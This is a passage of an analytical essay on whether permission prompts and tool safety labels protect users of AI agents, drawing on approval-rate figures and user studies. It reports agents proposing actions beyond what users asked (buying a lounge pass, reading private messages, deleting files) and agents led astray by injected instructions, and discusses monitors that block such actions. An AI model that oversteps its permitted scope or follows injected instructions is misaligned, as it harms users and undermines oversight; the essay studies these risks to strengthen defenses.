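The remaining 5.4% is roughly the damage that false "safe" labels would do. It covers only tools that a search program flagged as possibly destructive, for instance by a verb in the name. Including the destructive tools that the program missed raises the figure to at least 10.6% across all 41 clients. Some of these labels may reflect honest disagreement over what counts as destructive, as the human check suggests. The harmless pairs in the second row also come only from flagged tools, so prompts for ordinary tools could increase by a different amount.

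For these tools, a client can do more for its users by prompting when a label is missing than by correcting existing labels. That probably holds for OpenAI's flag too, but the percentages don't apply to it. Builders have more to gain from setting OpenAI's flag wrongly, because it controls a prompt they find annoying, while the protocol's labels describe an effect.

### Review before publication

Platforms can check the labels that authors choose. OpenAI, for example, requires correct labels on plugins and has rejected at least one plugin over them. Review gives authors a reason to label accurately, because a false label can delay publication, while an accurate one adds only an extra prompt.

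The reply is strongest for descriptive labels, because a reviewer can test them. A reviewer who found `x-openai-isConsequential: false` on a hotel's booking operation could not test it in the same way. They could only disagree with the author about what guests should have to confirm, and they would need a written standard to do that consistently.

Review before publication is a sensible answer to careless or dishonest authors, but it can't catch later changes to a tool's code. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published how many plugins it rejects over labels, or how often a label that passed review later turns out to be false, so nobody outside the company can tell how well review works.

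### Counting the flags

Researchers could answer much of the labelling question with a collection of GPT action schemas. They would first count how often the flag is `true`, `false` or absent for each HTTP method. The share of POST and DELETE operations marked `false` would be the most informative figure, because in those cases the author has deliberately loosened the default.

Researchers would then run a random sample of operations in test accounts and ask people who hadn't seen the flags which effects a user should confirm. They would need to separate schemas written by a service's owner from those written by unconnected builders. If the unconnected builders chose `false` for harmful operations much more often, the incentive to avoid prompts would be the likely cause. If both groups made the same mistakes, confusion about the flag would be a better explanation, and clearer documentation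 might fix it.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs, so there is little time left to collect their schemas. Copilot plugins will still use the flag, and studying them would be more useful because wrongly setting the flag to `false` in a plugin removes the prompt altogether.

### How often people approve

In its account of how it built Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August 2026, it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic does not give the number of prompts or users, or the period covered, for either figure, so the difference may not reflect a change in behaviour.

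Anthropic concludes from the 97% that many users click through by reflex, and notes that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The comparison suggests that people push back when they have something substantial to judge. But users also expect to revise plans, so they may reject one because they want a different design rather than because they spotted a danger.

Many users turn the prompts off. In a study by Anthropic, new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, 2026). The figures cover all interactive use by people who signed up after 19 September 2025, according to The Greek Courier's repost of Anthropic's text, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

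Anthropic interprets the rise as a gradual build-up of trust, but notes that Claude Code asked about every action by default, so some users may have been adjusting the product to their preferences. The people who reach several hundred sessions are also those who liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have been more trusting from the start.

The August article gives further figures on how people avoid prompts:

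- 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt.
- 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.
- 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

These habits also affect the 97% approval rate. Once a user silences the prompts for a command, later calls to that command go unreviewed and no longer count towards the rate.

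Interviews and bug reports help explain why users approve actions without careful review. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* described becoming less careful over time, and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and traced 105 partly to problems with user review. In 80 the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information (some reports involved both). These reports show how reviews fail but not how often, because people seldom report a prompt that worked.

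### What an approval rate hides

Even an exact approval rate can't show whether users read the prompts. It mixes two quantities, the approval of harmless proposals and the approval of dangerous ones:

approval rate = (1 − *p*) × *h* + *p* × *d*

Here *p* is the share of proposals that are dangerous, *h* is the share of harmless proposals that the user approves, and *d* is the share of dangerous proposals that the user approves. In the following invented cases, one proposal in a hundred is dangerous:

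| User | Approves of the harmless (*h*) | Approves of the dangerous (*d*) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every prompt | 98% | 0% | 97.0% |
| Never reads and refuses three in a hundred at random | 97% | 97% | 97.0% |
| Always approves the dangerous proposals | 98% | 100% | 98.0% |

The first two users have identical approval rates, even though the first is perfectly protected and the second has almost no protection. The third user approves every dangerous call, but their approval rate differs from the first user's by only one point, and a slightly better agent could just as easily cause that difference.

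As agents improve, *p* falls and the approval rate rises even if users behave as before. To find out whether prompts work, a platform has to measure *d*, which requires knowing which proposals were dangerous. Nobody knows this in advance in ordinary use, so researchers plant dangerous proposals.

### Experiments with planted actions

Research from before AI agents gives some reason to doubt that users read the prompts. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises older studies in which few people paid attention to the permissions an app requested on installation, and people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate. It also cites work showing that the effect of browser warnings depended strongly on their design. However, a browser warning usually interrupts something the user was doing, while an agent's prompt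 appears in the middle of work the user has delegated, so the percentages from older studies are a poor guide to those for agent prompts.

In the largest experiment on agent prompts, Anthropic tested auto mode on 1,053 planted commands. The same commands appeared in permission prompts shown to 1,053 paid testers, who worked in an environment set up for the study, where approving a command did nothing. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused.

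Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with fatigue. However, Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the planted prompt at random, and testers who got through 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start.

The study has other weaknesses as a measure of how real users behave. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless prompts they refused. Anthropic was also using the results to justify a change to its own product. Even so, 13.6% is so low that real users could be three times as careful and still approve most of the dangerous commands.

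Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and showed each of them 12 proposals from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send the auditor a file containing the individual invoices. The usual prompt shows the file's name and the recipient, both of which look fine.

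Each volunteer worked with one of four prompts. The plainest gave a short description of the action. The second added the exact inputs, and the third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. In one group of 34 people, the assistant asked about every action.

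| Study and prompt | Unwanted proposals approved | Wanted proposals approved |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: permission prompt | 910 of 1,053 (86.4%) | – |
| Hossain and colleagues: short description | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 110 of 120 (91.7%) |
| Hossain and colleagues: exact inputs | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 108 of 120 (90.0%) |
| Hossain and colleagues: instructions and log | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 105 of 120 (87.5%) |
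| Hossain and colleagues: linked steps | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 103 of 120 (85.8%) |
| Yan: prompt for every action | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 94.1% |

In the two studies that report approvals of both wanted and unwanted proposals, people approved far more of the wanted ones, so they were not approving proposals blindly. But unwanted proposals were much more common than in normal use, making up half of the total in one study and more than a third in the other, and judging proposals was the participants' only task. Anthropic's testers saw a single dangerous command while busy with something else, which is closer to how people use agents. The rarity of dangerous commands probably explains some of the gap between these results, but the studies differ in too many other ways to show that it does.

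Yan's 40.3% isn't an error rate either. Of the 34 people, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. Twelve let it permanently delete an old work timesheet, which is harder to excuse.

Yan's results give little support to the common platform practice of showing fewer prompts to make them more effective. For the 44 people in a second group, a model let eight routine actions run and asked only about the other ten, including all seven unwanted ones. They approved 46.1% of the unwanted actions, slightly more than the people who had to answer all 18 prompts. The simulated day was short, though, and Anthropic's figures suggest that fatigue may take more than 18 prompts to set in.

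A third group wrote standing rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. They then approved 66.8% of the unwanted actions they were asked about. One possible reason is that they felt they had already dealt with the risk by writing a rule. But Yan recruited some of this group later and without random assignment, so part of the difference may come from who was in it.

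More informative prompts look more promising. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers approved 55.0% of unwanted proposals when shown the short description and 24.2% when shown the linked steps. Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Linking those facts reduced approval by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points after statistical adjustment, but the interval ran from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase, so linking may have no effect.

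The better prompts also took longer to read. The median decision took 16.3 seconds with the short description and 33.2 seconds with the linked steps. For someone who answers 50 prompts a day, the difference adds up to about 14 minutes, and a person under time pressure may not take the extra time. A prompt this detailed makes sense for a payment but not for every file the agent opens.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* classes ChatGPT's prompts for custom actions among those with so little context that the user is "essentially guessing". If that is right, a tool author could set the flag correctly and still gain little, because the user has no basis for answering the prompt.

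More text alone doesn't solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who read a long display of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced hidden defects, and those who missed the defects were often very confident. Both studies concern how people review an agent's work, not how they respond to its requests for permission, but they suggest that platforms shouldn't rely on surveys in which users report feeling in control. Yan's participants reported high control in all three groups, including the one that approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions.

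### Confirmation against injected instructions

AWS offers no data for its claim that user confirmation protects against prompt injection. The protection depends on the user noticing that the proposed call isn't one they wanted.

The experiments put rough numbers on how often that would happen. Hossain and colleagues designed their study around agents that injected instructions have led astray. The short description led reviewers to stop 45% of the unwanted proposals, and the exact inputs raised this to 57%. Bedrock gives the developer's application the inputs of each call it holds, so a developer can easily provide the second kind of prompt. Anthropic's testers stopped 13.6% of commands that were dangerous on their face. (That study planted the text directly in the prompt and involved no attack on the agent.)

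On this evidence, confirmation prompts make a successful injection less likely, but a large share of attacks still succeed even when reviewers are attentive. Confirmation is worth requiring before a deletion or a payment, since the alternative on Bedrock is no check at all. However, it is a poor reason to give an agent access that would be dangerous without the confirmation prompt.

A restriction that doesn't depend on the user's attention seems to work better. Hossain and colleagues also ran their monitoring software as an automatic barrier, which blocked any action it classified as breaking the user's instructions or couldn't assess. For one agent, the share of runs with a harmful effect fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. But the barrier needs a clear statement of what the user has forbidden, and most people who chat with an assistant never write one.

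In Anthropic's experiment, people added little to an automatic check. The testers refused only six of the planted commands that auto mode missed, which would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and people who work on riskier systems may prefer to approve each step themselves.

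Prompts stop some real mistakes. Some of the 52 dangerous actions in Anthropic's earlier test of auto mode came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action. Those employees knew the systems their agents were working on, and perhaps also what an agent could break.

### Decoys in real work

A better experiment would follow people through several weeks of their own work. Volunteers would agree in advance to see occasional decoy prompts, made-up requests that do nothing if approved. The decoys would have to be rare, perhaps one in several hundred prompts, since people who expect a trick will read more carefully.

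Researchers could then randomly vary how many ordinary prompts each person gets and how much each prompt explains. They would have to report refusals of both decoys and genuine requests, because a user who refuses everything catches every decoy. If people caught most decoys at five prompts a day but few at fifty, tool authors and platforms would have good reason to reserve prompts for the worst actions. If people missed most decoys even at five a day with clear explanations, a more accurate flag would hardly help, and platforms would do better to limit what the agent can do.

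Platforms could supply part of the answer now, because they know how many prompts each user has seen and often whether the user undid an action soon after approving it. Anthropic could publish the counts behind its 97%, broken down by type of action and by the user's experience. Those figures would show whether people treat a request to delete a database differently from a request to list a folder, though not how many dangerous calls users had approved without noticing.
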